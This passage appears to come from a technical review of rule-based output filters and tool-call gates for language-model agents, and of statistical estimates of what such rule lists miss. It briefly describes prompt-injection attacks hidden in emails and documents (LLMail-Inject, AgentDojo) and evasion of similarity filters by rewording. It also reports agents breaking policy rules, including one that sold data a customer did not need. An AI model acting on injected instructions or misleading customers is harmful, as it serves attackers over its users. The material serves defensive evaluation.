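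A class table can fail in the same way. In a retail task about office products, one checker identified the products using a keyword list that didn't include "headphones", so it counted two office items instead of three and rejected nine correct solutions.

Yin and colleagues chose these cases to explain failures, so the cases don't show how often a permitted list is at fault. Across all 222 tasks, though, false rejections were more common than false acceptances. The 19 models' checkers accepted between 21% and 70% of correct solutions, depending on the model, and rejected between 79% and 96% of incorrect ones. Records for nine of the models show that at least 88% of the false rejections came from checkers that rejected every solution to their task, which would score very well on a test that contained only violations.

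The same omission might do less damage in a tool-call gate. The gate would block one query, and the agent could perhaps finish the task without it, whereas the checker rejected the whole solution. An owner can also limit the risk by applying default deny only to calls that change something and allowing all read-only queries. That design would have made the dispute history available, but it would also expose any confidential record that the agent's tools can read.

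## Experiments in extending the rule list

Researchers have tried to extend incomplete lists by looking for new rules in records of past failures, in the written policy, and in variants of the rules already listed. Some of the new rules missed what they were meant to catch, and many blocked outputs that the policy permits.

### Filters learned from a model's mistakes

Language models tend to repeat their mistakes, so a few rules can sometimes catch many failures. In *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models*, Kim, Berg-Kirkpatrick and D'Antoni (2026) used this tendency to build prefix filters, which are short programs that check a model's output during generation and reject it as soon as they detect an error.

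In one task, models wrote functions in the programming language TypeScript. Kim and colleagues collected 500 attempts from each model and ran them through a compiler, which accepts valid programs and gives an error code for the rest. They grouped the failures by error code. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, compared each group with valid programs and wrote Python functions to recognise the error. A function became a filter only if it caught failures in its group and almost never rejected a valid program. If it didn't qualify, GPT-5.4 mini was told why and could try again a limited number of times.

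When a filter rejects some text, the system discards it and the model starts again. Kim and colleagues ran the whole procedure three times, each time collecting new attempts with the earlier filters switched on. In one case, the share of TypeScript programs that compiled rose from 16% to 70%. Qwen2.5-1.5B, the smallest of the five models, solved 29 of 50 programming problems at least once in ten attempts with filters, compared with 16 without them, so the filters weren't just favouring trivial programs. But with filters it also needed about ten times as many tokens per program, because it had to start again so often.

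A few filters accounted for most of the errors caught. When Qwen2.5-7B wrote code in MLIR, a language used inside compilers, its 20 filters caught 74% of the invalid outputs, and the three most active caught 52%. One of those three checked for only three nonexistent operations and triggered on 35% of the errors.

In the test most like text filtering, models had to summarise workplace dialogues without revealing private data. Many of the filters looked for phrases such as "approved by" followed by a name. The filters caught between 83% and 95% of the leaking summaries from four of the models, and 56% from the fifth. The summaries still contained about as many permitted details as before. However, a leak detector made for the study identified the leaks, so these rates exclude any that it missed.

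### When one error replaces another

Before filtering, 260 of Qwen2.5-1.5B's 500 TypeScript programs failed with a common syntax error, and 23 failed because they used an undefined name. After the first round of filters, the syntax error occurred in 7 of 500 programs, but undefined names occurred in 51.

The regeneration formula from the theory section predicts nearly the same increase even if the model did not switch to a new mistake. To reduce the syntax error to 7 in 500, the filters would have to reject about 257 of the original programs. If they rejected nothing else, undefined names would make up 23 of the remaining 243, or 9.5%. That is about 47 per 500, close to the 51 that Kim and colleagues found. The second round of learning then produced an effective filter for undefined names.

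More rounds don't always help. With Llama 3.1 8B, the kinds of errors changed between rounds but the share of programs that compiled didn't rise, though it stayed well above the unfiltered level. Kim and colleagues don't know whether further rounds would raise that share or only spread the errors across more kinds.

Filters can also be wrong for a model they weren't tested on. One filter rejects any program that begins with blank space, which is safe for Qwen2.5-1.5B because it almost never begins a valid program that way. But Gemma 3 12B often puts blank lines before a correct solution, so the same filter would reject most of its programs. Anyone who replaces the model should retest the old rules on the new model's correct outputs.

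### Rejecting relations that resemble past errors

An extractor also repeats its mistakes, and Ming, Han and colleagues (2026), in *ANCHOR-RE*, used these mistakes to write rules for rejecting false relations. Their system reads sentences from biomedical papers and identifies the relation, if any, between two named things. Its most common mistake is finding relations that the sentence doesn't state. For example, it read a sentence about detecting circulating DNA to identify cancer and concluded that the DNA was associated with cancer.

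To build the bank of errors, Ming and colleagues ran the model on labelled training sentences and collected its false relations. A language model turned these into general questions to ask about later predictions, such as whether two things merely appear near a verb that suggests a relation. The researchers also gave the language model correct predictions so that it could revise any questions that would reject those too. When the system is used, a second call to a language model checks each predicted relation against the questions for that type of relation. If any question reveals a known error, the system changes the prediction to "no relation". Applying these written rules requires a judgement about meaning, so the results are less repeatable than those of a lookup.

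With GPT-5 on the SemRepGS test set, this check raised precision, the share of reported relations that were correct, from 54.1% to 57.6%, but lowered the share of true relations that the system reported from 85.3% to 81.6%. For every 1,000 true relations in the text, the check removed about 123 false reports and 37 correct ones. On a set of sentences about drug interactions, it raised overall accuracy from 84.1% to 88.1%, again with some loss of true relations.

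Whether this is a good trade depends on what happens to a rejected relation. Rejecting a relation keeps a possible falsehood out of a database of research findings, but in the medicines assistant's filter it lets the output through. If the check correctly rejects the relation extracted from "Never take sildenafil with nitroglycerin", the filter stops blocking a useful warning. But if the check rejects a correct relation, the filter releases dangerous advice. Because the error bank contains only reasons to reject relations, it would make this filter more lenient.

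### Replaying new rules on old runs

A program can test a new rule for an agent's actions on records of earlier runs before anyone switches it on. *MetaAct* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with agents in text-based simulations, including science experiments (ScienceWorld) and online shopping (WebShop). In some ScienceWorld tasks, for example, the agent must select the thermometer before the object it is testing, and the wrong order can end the task at once.

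A language model reads records of failed and successful runs and proposes rules. Instead of writing its own code, it picks from six types of rule, such as "do A before B" or "don't repeat an action that changed nothing", and fills in the details. A fixed program turns each proposal into a guard and tests it by replaying the old runs. To pass, the guard must block at least one action in 30% or more of the failed runs, no more than 10% of the actions in successful runs, and no more than 15% of the actions that had an effect in a wider set of reasonably good runs. If the guard fails, the model is given the good actions the guard blocked and the wasted ones it missed, and tries again.

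The table shows the ScienceWorld results after Zhao and colleagues removed the replay check. Their "coverage" is the share of failed runs in which a guard blocks an action, whether or not that action caused the failure.

| Measure | With replay check | Without replay check |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of failed runs | 21.1% | 43.3% |
| Harmful blocking | 0.0% | 6.9% |
| Violation rate | 16.7% | 22.9% |
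| Task score (out of 100) | 50.8 | 48.4 |

Without the check, coverage doubled, but part of the increase came from blocking correct actions. The agents also broke the rules more often and scored slightly worse. These last two differences come from three repetitions of 60 tasks and may be noise, but neither suggests that the extra coverage was useful.

Successful runs also matter when the model writes rules. In an early WebShop trial, Zhao and colleagues gave it only failed runs, and the resulting rules wrongly blocked actions in 61.4% of successful runs. Good and bad runs share many steps, so a model given only failed runs can't identify which steps caused the failures.

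The replay check reduces this problem but does not eliminate it. In a larger pool of candidate rules, the rules that the check accepted had a harmful blocking rate of 6.5% on new runs, compared with 23.1% for the rules it rejected.

The finished rules seem useful. On ScienceWorld, with DeepSeek-V4-flash as the agent, they raised the average score from 44.5 to 54.6, while putting the same rules in the prompt made almost no difference. The share of runs that broke the rules fell from 70% to zero, but Zhao and colleagues counted violations with the same guards that blocked them. The score is better evidence because the simulation calculates it separately from the guards.

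### Compiling a written policy into rules

A policy document can supply rules before anything has gone wrong. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a compiler that turns such a document into a tool-call gate. The compiler splits the document into clauses, and a language model makes five attempts at proposing rules for each one, choosing a condition from a fixed vocabulary and naming the tools it should apply to. A program then checks each proposal against the tool definitions, repairs or rejects the faulty ones, and keeps the rules that appear in a majority of the attempts.

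Yu and colleagues used the open model gemma-4-26B to compile the airline and retail policies from τ²-Bench, the customer-service benchmark in the previous section. The table shows how many proposed rules had structural faults.

| Fault | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the tool needed to satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| The rule demands the user's confirmation for read-only tools | 5 | 0 |
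| The rule needs an argument that the tool doesn't have | 8 | 1 |
| No available tool can ever satisfy the rule | 5 | 0 |
| The rule covers every tool and can't be narrowed | 11 | 2 |
| Total | 29 of 79 | 7 of 53 |

The retail policy requires the agent to authenticate the user at the start of a conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two lookup tools that perform it. A gate with that rule would have made every retail task impossible. Exempting those two tools fixed the rule.

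After repairs, voting and merging duplicates, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained. When Yu and colleagues left out the checks, most rules in both sets could not work. A stronger model made some of the same kinds of errors, so better extraction alone may not be enough.

A rule can pass all these checks and still have the wrong meaning. One telecoms policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler produced a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time they are appropriate. The rule used a real tool and a condition that could be true or false, so it had no structural fault.

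Yu and colleagues found the mistake by replaying the rule on recorded runs in which an agent without a gate had completed its task. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in those runs. The same condition refused none of 44 calls to a different tool, which restores a phone line, so the owner needed to remove the condition only from the payment tool.

The replay flags a rule only if the rule refuses at least 90% of a tool's calls in successful runs. This threshold catches a reversed rule, but not one that blocks half of the legitimate calls. The replay flagged nothing on the airline and retail tasks, where the highest refusal rate was 83%, for a tool called only six times. Some of those refusals may have been correct, because an agent can break a rule and still complete the task.

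### What the compiled rules gained

Yu and colleagues scored violations against a hand-written list of rules separate from the gate's own. On the airline tasks, the share of the agent's state-changing calls that broke a rule on that list fell from 66.3% without the gate to 2.6% with it. On the retail tasks, it fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. The airline agent also made far fewer changes with the gate, 116 compared with 353, a drop that the violation rate doesn't reflect.

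Blocking didn't clearly reduce task success. With blocking, the agent completed 48% of airline tasks, up from 39%, and 50% of retail tasks, down from 52%, but either change could be due to chance. The airline gain was clearer when Yu and colleagues required the agent to complete the same task in two, three or four runs.

The hand-written list also had gaps. An audit of 160 calls found three violations that it had missed, all under two retail rules about refunds and exchanges. After Yu and colleagues added these rules, the measured retail violation rate with the gate rose from 3.3% to 6.9%. The rate rose because the original list had missed about half of the violations that the longer one found, not because the gate had changed.

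In another test, a repair improved security but greatly reduced the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed. Some compiled rules for AgentDojo, the benchmark of attacks hidden in data, were meant to stop the agent from acting on targets that the user hadn't named. One rule for a workplace chat service checked an argument that its tool didn't have, so it never triggered. The compiler replaced the rule's condition with a broader one that checked every argument naming a target. Attacks that led to a harmful call fell from 15 of 105 to none, but the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 57.1% to 14.3%. Many ordinary requests require the agent to act on a name or an address that it finds in a document, which the broader rule doesn't allow.

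### Restrictions that reach beyond their section

A policy written in prose can mislead even a careful reader. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati, whose lemma about unlisted violations appears in the theory section, examined five public access-control policies available both as prose and as formal rules. One of the researchers and three language models wrote prohibitions from the prose, and the models couldn't see the formal rules. A program then tested each prohibition on every possible request, up to 794,250 for one policy, to see whether it blocked any that the formal rules permit.

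Only two of the policies, one about business documents and one about a workforce, contained explicit restrictions such as "only X may do Y". The table shows how many prohibitions based on these restrictions were too broad. The last two columns show how many permitted requests each writer's full set of prohibitions would block.

| Writer | Prohibitions that were too broad | Permitted requests blocked, documents | Permitted requests blocked, workforce |
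|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 16 of 23 | 51.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 of 36 | 15.9% | 54.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22 of 38 | 26.5% | 59.3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 23 of 35 | 70.2% | 78.0% |

One rule in the documents policy lets auditors read invoices, although another sentence, "Only members of the sales department can send, view, or search invoices," seems to prohibit it. The formal policy permits any request that at least one rule allows, so "only" applied to just one part of the document. About 97% of the wrongly blocked requests were permitted by a rule other than the one behind the prohibition.

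Reading each faulty prohibition more narrowly, as applying just to the organisation named in its section, repaired 11 of 79. The word "only" usually applied to a subsection, and the data had no field that a prohibition could use to identify one. In the invoice example, the auditors and the sales department belong to the same bank, so a prohibition limited to that bank would still cover both.

Of the 113 prohibitions the language models wrote, 12 blocked no possible request. One restricted registered private receivers of documents, but all the private receivers in the data were unregistered. Such a rule makes the list longer without adding coverage, yet it would pass a test that checks only for false blocks.

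After the faulty prohibitions were removed, the remaining ones blocked no permitted requests. They still covered up to 3% of the forbidden requests in the documents policy and 15% to 50% of those in the workforce policy. These figures count each possible request once, so the practical effect would depend on how often people make each one.

This check was possible because each policy already had a formal version that specified what it permitted. The owner of the medicines filter has no complete list of acceptable advice, so someone would have to test new rules on a sample of such advice.

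### Variants of sentences already listed

The simplest way to extend a list is to widen the rules already on it. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati tested this by removing one condition at a time from the researcher's correct prohibitions. For prohibitions based on explicit restrictions, 14 of the 21 wider versions blocked permitted requests. A correct rule may therefore be hard to widen without causing such errors.

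Another method tries to make each entry cover more wordings of the same meaning. In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) built such a blocklist for a public security challenge that used a simulated email assistant. The list contained messages from the first phase of the challenge and was meant to block those messages and close paraphrases of them in the second phase. It checked incoming emails rather than the assistant's outputs, but an output filter could use the same method.

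The filter blocks a new sentence when its similarity to a listed one reaches a threshold. Abdelnabi and colleagues set a separate threshold for each listed sentence. They generated variants of the sentence with a paraphrasing program and used conformal prediction to set the threshold from those variants.

Conformal prediction is a general method for choosing thresholds with a known error rate. In its standard form, one measures the distance between the listed sentence and each of *n* paraphrases, sorts the distances from smallest to largest, and chooses a tolerated miss rate α:

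```
threshold = the k-th smallest distance,
            where k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up
```

With 99 paraphrases and a tolerated miss rate of 5%, *k* is 95. If the engine produces another paraphrase in the same way, the new paraphrase is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th by distance, so it has at least a 95% chance of falling within the threshold. This chance is an average over many possible sets of paraphrases, and an unlucky set can give a threshold that misses more than 5% of new paraphrases.

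The standard guarantee holds only if new variants come from the same source as the ones used to set the threshold. A person who rewords a sentence to get it past the filter is a different source and may produce variants much further from the original, so the guarantee could fail even though the calculation was correct.

It also doesn't limit false blocks. "Never take sildenafil with nitroglycerin" differs by only a few words from dangerous advice, so a similarity filter could well block both. If a sentence's paraphrases vary widely, its threshold will be loose and the filter will block more harmless text. The owner would need a second sample, made up of permitted messages, to measure how often this happens.

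Paraphrases preserve meaning, so they don't help when the list covers sildenafil but omits tadalafil. An engine that rewrites advice about sildenafil should never produce advice about tadalafil. For a filter based on relations, adding paraphrases is more like improving the extractor than lengthening the list.

### Weighing added coverage against false blocks

Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs violate the policy. A new rule catches 5% of the violations (5 outputs), all of which the filter had missed, and wrongly blocks 1% of the permitted outputs (9 outputs). The owner should add the rule only if releasing a violation is at least 1.8 times as bad as blocking a permitted output.

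If only 10 of the 1,000 outputs are violations, the same rule blocks 20 permitted outputs for every violation it stops. Rules against rare violations therefore have to be very accurate on permitted text. A test on past violations can't measure that accuracy, because the rule would catch 5% of them in both cases.

A small sample of permitted cases can miss a fault that affects few requests. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati calculate that if a rule wrongly blocks 400 of 600,000 possible requests, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 51% chance of missing all of them. Such a fault may matter little on average but still affect the same few people, such as a bank's auditors, every time. An owner can look for it more efficiently by choosing test cases from other parts of the policy that mention the same people or records.

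Rules that pass separately can also cause problems together. Zhao and colleagues combined growing numbers of rules that had each passed the replay check. The share of actions blocked rose from 35% with only a task's own rules to 45% with a large compatible set, and to 51% when the rules overlapped. Yu and colleagues found that two rules can deadlock if each blocks the tool needed to satisfy the other, and their checks don't detect this. The owner therefore has to test the whole list again after adding a rule.

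### Failures that nobody has recorded

Learning rules from a model's failures requires enough examples of failure. Gemma 3 12B wrote valid TypeScript 95% of the time, so Kim and colleagues had only 25 invalid programs to learn from, and the resulting filters caught 4% of the model's errors. A good model's remaining mistakes may be too rare or too varied for this method, even if some are serious.

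Filters learned from one model also catch a smaller share of other models' errors. On average, the MLIR filters caught 69% of the errors made by the model they were learned from, but 24% of those made by the other models. For molecules, the figures were 57% and 14%. The filters for private data transferred better, at 83% and 68%, because all the models tended to leak names in similar phrases.

Even a recorded failure may not lead to a working rule. Of the proposals that failed Zhao and colleagues' replay check, 71% blocked nothing in the failed runs that had prompted them. The model had often described the problem but couldn't turn that description into a rule that caught it. Adding a new type of rule for one common problem didn't increase the number of tasks for which the system found acceptable rules.

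As the theory section showed, violations that no new rule describes remain as common among unlisted outputs as before. A policy document can reduce these violations before the first failure, but only if the compiler turns the relevant clause into a rule. Of the 40 retail violations that got past Yu and colleagues' gate, 21 broke the two rules about refunds and exchanges, which the compiled set didn't contain.

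## Audits and statistical estimates of what a list misses

Coverage is the share of violating outputs that the list catches. An owner can estimate it from a fair sample of violating outputs, without knowing everything the list misses. The hard part is getting a fair sample and labelling it correctly.

### Labelling a sample without the rules

In the most direct method, the owner records the model's first drafts before the filter acts on them and draws a random sample. Experts who know the intended policy but haven't seen the rule list mark each violation and write down the relation behind it. Someone else then counts how many of those relations are on the list. Because the count uses the experts' relations instead of the extractor's, a brand name that the extractor misses isn't counted as a gap in the list.

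Suppose the experts read 2,000 drafts and find 100 violations, of which the list describes 80. The estimated coverage is 80%, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from 71% to 87%. The estimate's precision depends on the number of violations found, so the experts have to read more drafts when violations are rare. If one draft in 1,000 violates the policy, they have to read about 100,000 drafts to find 100 violations.

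The sample has to include outputs from before filtering. If the extractor worked perfectly and the experts saw only released outputs, the filter would already have removed the 80 listed violations. All the violations the experts found would be unlisted, and the list's coverage would seem to be zero.

Experts who have read the list may mark only the pairs on it, which would make coverage look close to 100%. Language models used as labellers can also be influenced by what they are told. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) tested this in proofreading by including the expected number of errors in the prompt. GPT-4o's score for reporting the right number rose from 0.814 to 0.996, but its score for finding the actual errors rose only from 0.364 to 0.375. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score for finding them rose more, from 0.277 to 0.509. This evidence is indirect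 because the prompt revealed a number of errors, not a list of rules, but it supports the paper's advice to keep labellers blind by default.

### Checking outputs that have already passed

A sample of released outputs can be used to estimate how many violations get through, but it can't give coverage by itself. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports such a check on a system that answers questions from European cardiology guidelines. A verifier had accepted 14,274 of the system's claims. Experts reviewed 100 of these blind and found five errors, all small deviations from the guidelines, such as a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of 170.

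The sample overrepresented claims that a second automated judge had disputed. Of those, 27.3% were wrong, compared with 2.2% of the randomly chosen claims, so the raw error rate of 5% is too high. The percentages fit 3 errors in 11 claims and 2 in 89, so the 27.3% figure is very rough. Weighting the two groups by their real sizes gives an error rate of 3.2%, or about 452 wrong claims, with a 95% interval from 95 to 963.

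The owner of a filter could combine such an estimate with the number of correct blocks to estimate recall. If the filter has correctly blocked 1,350 violations and released about 450, its recall is about 75%. With an interval as wide as the one in the cardiology study, recall could be from 58% to 93%. Sampling more of the outputs that a second judge disputes can find more violations with little extra effort, provided the owner weights the results afterwards.

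### Generating situations that nobody has tested

An agent that has no users yet has no real usage to sample, so Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) generated test situations in *Who Tests the Testers*. They wanted to know how much unsafe behaviour remains when an agent has all the rules that an existing safety benchmark implies.

Most such benchmarks contain no rules that a program can check, so the team derived rules from the test cases. A language model wrote one rule for each case, beginning with "MUST" or "MUST NOT". A program picked the rule that made the most unsafe cases safe, set those cases aside and repeated this with the rest. People then removed duplicates, which left between 7 and 20 rules for each of 12 environments, such as email or travel booking. By construction, the rules cover every case in the benchmark they came from.

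A second procedure finds new cases by giving a language model the descriptions of an agent's tools. The model lists chains of tool calls that a user might trigger and the step where each could go wrong. For example, a user asks an agent to forward financial results to "the billing head". The contact search returns both an employee and an outside contractor, and the agent emails the confidential file to whichever contact is listed first. The model then turns each of these patterns into concrete requests, varying the user's job and how much the user leaves to the agent. The team generated 500 cases for each environment, 20 from each of 25 patterns.

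The researchers added the benchmark's rules to the agent's prompt one at a time and, after each addition, removed the cases that a judge model now considered safe. The uncovered rate is the share of the 500 cases that remained unsafe after the last rule was added. The table shows the average rate across each benchmark's four environments.

| Source of the rules | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama 3.1 8B |
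|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | 60% | 59% | 20% |
| AgentHarm | 16% | 8% | 15% |
| ToolSafety | 60% | 22% | 22% |

Chen and colleagues summarise their results as more than 20% uncovered, but on AgentHarm no environment reached 20% with any of these models. Stronger models also had lower uncovered rates. With GPT-5 as the agent, the rate was between 6.6% and 13.4% in five Agent-SafetyBench environments. The judge is wrong about 8.5% of the time, so its mistakes could account for a good part of these rates.

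These rates don't measure how much a list covers in ordinary use, because the model was prompted to discard patterns that simple rules would block, which made the cases deliberately hard. The rates also depend on how the cases are written. With the same 12 email rules and GPT-4o mini as the agent, 56% of the cases from the two-step procedure were not covered, compared with 32% when a model listed possible failures in a single step. Because the rules were in the prompt, an agent could also ignore a rule that applied or extend one to a situation it didn't mention, which a rule-based filter would not do. The procedure is more useful for finding missing rules than for estimating how often they will matter.

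The rules lowered the success rate on 100 ordinary tasks by an average of 5 percentage points. Chen and colleagues regard this as no real loss, but success fell in all 12 combinations of model and environment, usually by one task in 25. Each task had only one correct course of action, so the test may understate how often the rules interfere with vaguer requests.

### Kinds that occur only once

The owner of a list can also use a sample of violations to estimate what share of future violations the list would miss even if it had a rule for everything in the sample. Suppose experts label 200 violations and sort them into kinds, each of which a single rule would forbid. If 30 of the violations are the only ones of their kind, then about 30/200, or 15%, of future violations will be of kinds absent from the sample. A list with a rule for every kind in the sample would therefore have coverage of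 about 85%.

If we remove one of the 200 violations at random and treat it as the next to arrive, there is a 30 in 200 chance that its kind does not appear among the other 199, because 30 of the violations are each the only example of their kind.

I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed the idea behind the Good–Turing estimate while trying to break the Enigma cipher in the Second World War, according to *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022). The method estimates the total share of unseen kinds, not the probability of any particular one, so an estimate of 15% could reflect one common gap that the sample missed or, more probably, hundreds of rare ones.

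With 200 cases, the estimate can be far off. For a sample of *n* independent violations, a general bound says that with probability at least 1 − γ,

```
error ≤ 1/n + 2.42 × √( ln(4/γ) / n )
```

At 95% confidence (γ = 0.05), the error is at most about 36 percentage points for 200 violations and 4 for 20,000. An estimate of 15% from 200 violations is therefore compatible with any value from 0 to 51%.

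The error is often much smaller than the bound, which has to hold for every possible distribution. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, simulated software with 20 equally common bugs. After 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true unseen share 27.7%. The estimate is conservative only on average, although they describe it as a conservative upper bound. In their simulation, it was below the true value in 47% of samples of that size, so an owner who needs a ceiling has to add a margin.

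Small unseen shares are especially hard to estimate. If no kind occurs exactly once, the estimate is zero, but unseen kinds may still exist. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no estimator of the unseen share can keep its relative error small for every distribution. Without assumptions about how common the rare kinds are, an owner can't reliably tell an unseen share of 0.1% from one of 0.01%.

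The sample must also preserve how often each violation occurred. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas warn against using a bug list with one entry per bug. In such a list every kind occurs once, so the formula would always give 100%. They also distinguish user-reported bugs from those found by automatic test generators, because the way a generator produces tests determines how often it hits each bug. The same objection applies to the cases that Chen and colleagues generated.

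### How finely to divide the kinds

*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) applies the idea to deployed machine-learning systems. It defines blind-spot mass as the share of real use that falls into situations with fewer than τ examples in the data. If τ is 1, this is the share of unseen situations, which the Good–Turing formula estimates. A higher τ also includes situations with too few examples for a reliable test.

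With a threshold of five, the reported blind-spot mass is about 95% both for movement data from wrist sensors and for 275 hospital admissions grouped by the start of the main diagnosis code. Both figures come from observed frequencies, which assign unseen situations a probability of zero. The hospital result therefore means about 261 of the 275 admissions had a main diagnosis group that appeared fewer than five times in the data. This shows how sparse the data are, but it doesn't estimate how many future admissions will have a diagnosis group that never appeared.

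Blind-spot mass rises when the categories are finer, as Pal and colleagues found when they increased the number of categories in a public set of movement data from 14 to 78. The 95% figure for wrist sensors also came from especially fine categories, so its agreement with the hospital figure may be a coincidence.

The owner of a medicines filter also has to choose what counts as one kind. Suppose one output in a sample recommends tadalafil with nitroglycerin and another recommends vardenafil with nitroglycerin. If each drug pair is a kind, both kinds occur once and both raise the estimate. If the kind is "any PDE5 inhibitor with any nitrate", it occurs twice and neither output raises the estimate. The second count is correct only if the owner writes the class rule and puts both drugs in the class table.

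### Deciding when to stop looking

An owner who recalculates the estimate after every batch of outputs and stops at the first reassuring figure will often stop too early. Each check is another chance for a lucky result, and an ordinary 95% bound is valid only for a single check scheduled in advance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound that remains valid however often the tester checks it.

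The method works like a series of bets. Suppose the owner wants to reject the claim that at least 5% of outputs contain a new kind of failure. A gambler starts with £1 and bets against the claim. Each output without a new kind of failure multiplies the money by 1.05, and each output with one multiplies it by 0.05. If the claim is true, the gambler can't expect to make a profit, and the chance of ever reaching £20 is at most one in 20. So if the gambler reaches £20, the owner can reject the claim with 95% confidence. A run of 62 outputs without a new kind of failure would be enough. The actual procedure combines bets of many sizes and starting points, because new kinds of failure are common early in testing and a gambler who started then would lose nearly all the money.

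On records of people using coding agents, this bound was tighter than a Good–Turing bound, even when the Good–Turing bound was not corrected for repeated checks.

Li and colleagues let the tester decide what counts as new. The tester could count a failure as new if no existing fix would deal with it, which for a filter means that no rule describes it. The paper's bound applies to the share of all outputs that are violations of a new kind. If 10% of outputs are violations and 15% of those are of new kinds, the share is 1.5%.

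### Comparing two lists

An owner with no record of outputs may still have two lists of forbidden relations written by different people. The overlap between the lists could help estimate how many relations both miss. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way, by catching two samples and counting the animals that appear in both, and software engineers have used the overlap between inspectors' findings to estimate the number of bugs.

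Suppose one list has 60 relations, the other has 50, and 30 are on both. The second list contains half of the first list's relations. If it also contains half of all relations, its 50 entries imply a total of 100:

```
total ≈ 60 × 50 / 30 = 100
```

The two lists together contain 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different relations, so merging them would cover about 80% by count. From chance alone, the total could be from about 84 to 115, which would put the merged coverage between 70% and 95%. Coverage by frequency, which determines how many violations the filter can catch, could be higher or lower.

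The calculation assumes that a relation's presence on one list doesn't make it more likely to be on the other. Lists that draw on a common source break this assumption. Suppose there are 200 relations, and both authors begin by copying the same 40 from a handbook. One then adds 20 of their own and the other adds 10, with one addition in common. The lists again have 60 and 50 entries but now share 41, so the formula gives a total of 73. The merged list has 69 relations and seems 94% complete, although it contains only 35% of the true total.

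Leaving out the handbook gives 20 × 10 / 1 = 200 relations beyond it, which is much closer to the true 160. But an estimate based on a single shared entry is very unreliable, since a second shared entry would have halved it. Even without copying, two authors' lists can overlap too much, making the estimate too low, because both authors will remember the famous interactions. Lists by specialists in different fields may overlap so little that the estimate is too high.

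Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, examines 456 recorded runs of a telecoms agent from τ²-Bench. The benchmark's scoring failed 231 runs, and a monitor trained on those scores flagged 183, including 161 of the same runs. The two-list formula would put the total at about 263 faulty runs, of which the two sources together had found 253, or 96%. But when Huang added a check against 19 written rules and another on whether the agent's information supported its actions, the number of flagged runs rose to 407. (That total leaves out a 20th rule, about message format, which the agent broke in 452 runs.) The comparison is partly unfair to the formula because the added checks look for other kinds of fault. Even so, the monitor had learned from the benchmark's scores, and Huang counts sources that share labels as a single source of evidence.

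### When a test finds no violations

One of Huang's 20 rules allows the agent at most one tool call per message. It applied in all 456 runs, and the agent never broke it. If the true violation rate is *p*, the chance of no violations in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest rate that the result doesn't rule out at 95% confidence:

```
upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)
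            = 1 − 0.05^(1/114)  ≈  2.6%
```

Huang uses 114 for *n* because the 456 runs consist of 114 tasks with four attempts each. An agent that handles a task correctly once will probably do so again, so repeats add less evidence than new tasks would. Treating all 456 runs as independent would give a bound of 0.66%, which is too low. The bound is about 3/*n*, so an owner who wants to rule out a rate of 0.1% needs about 3,000 independent tasks without a violation.

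The bound applies to one rule at a time. For several rules, Huang adds up the bounds and also the chances that each bound is wrong. If ten rules each have an upper bound of 2.6% at 95% confidence, the share of runs that break at least one rule is below 26%, but with only 50% confidence.

No bound covers a requirement that nobody wrote down. Another of Huang's rules requires the agent to check a customer's data usage before selling more data, and the agent did so in all 181 runs where the rule applied. In one of those runs, it found that the customer had used 8.7 of 15 gigabytes, told the customer that plenty was left, and sold another gigabyte for $2. The sale also followed the rules on price checks and maximum size. None of the 20 rules forbade selling data to someone who didn't need it, so more runs without a violation of those rules would give no information about this fault. For the same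 reason, Huang doesn't assume that the 49 runs no method flagged were compliant.

### When the estimates no longer apply

An estimate from a sample describes the users and the system that produced the sample. Suppose a list covers 90% of the violations in answers to clinicians and 60% of those in answers to patients. If patients account for a fifth of the violations, overall coverage is 84%. If patients later account for 70%, coverage drops to 69%, even though the list is the same. The owner can correct for this shift by reweighting the two groups, and Li and colleagues extend their bound to cases where the tested tasks differ from those in deployment. Reweighting can't correct for new users who ask about topics absent from the sample.

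A new model can make different mistakes, as Kim and colleagues found when they tried one model's filters on others. Huang treats any change to the model, the prompt or the tools as a new deployment that needs its own evidence. A new rule can also change the mix of violations if the filter asks the model to regenerate rejected answers. The owner should therefore draw a fresh sample after a large update to the list.

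People who look for gaps are a harder problem because they don't choose requests at random and can reuse any gap they find. Huang therefore treats results from attack tests as evidence about attacks only. An estimate from ordinary use is also a poor guide to what an attacker will find. The owner can pay testers to search for gaps and write a rule for each one they report. But the number of gaps they find depends on their skill and how long they search, so it doesn't show how many more a more determined person could find.

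## Curated rule sets tested on real and unfamiliar cases

People write and check a curated rule set for one task and often test it on cases from that task. Such a test usually overstates how well the filter will work in open-ended deployment, where the requests, subjects and possible outputs aren't fixed in advance.

One cause is that the same people often write both the rules and the test cases, so they forget the same things in both (see the theory section). Each test also covers a fixed subject, so a test of drug pairs contains no questions about herbal remedies or vaccines, though patients will ask a medicines chatbot about both.

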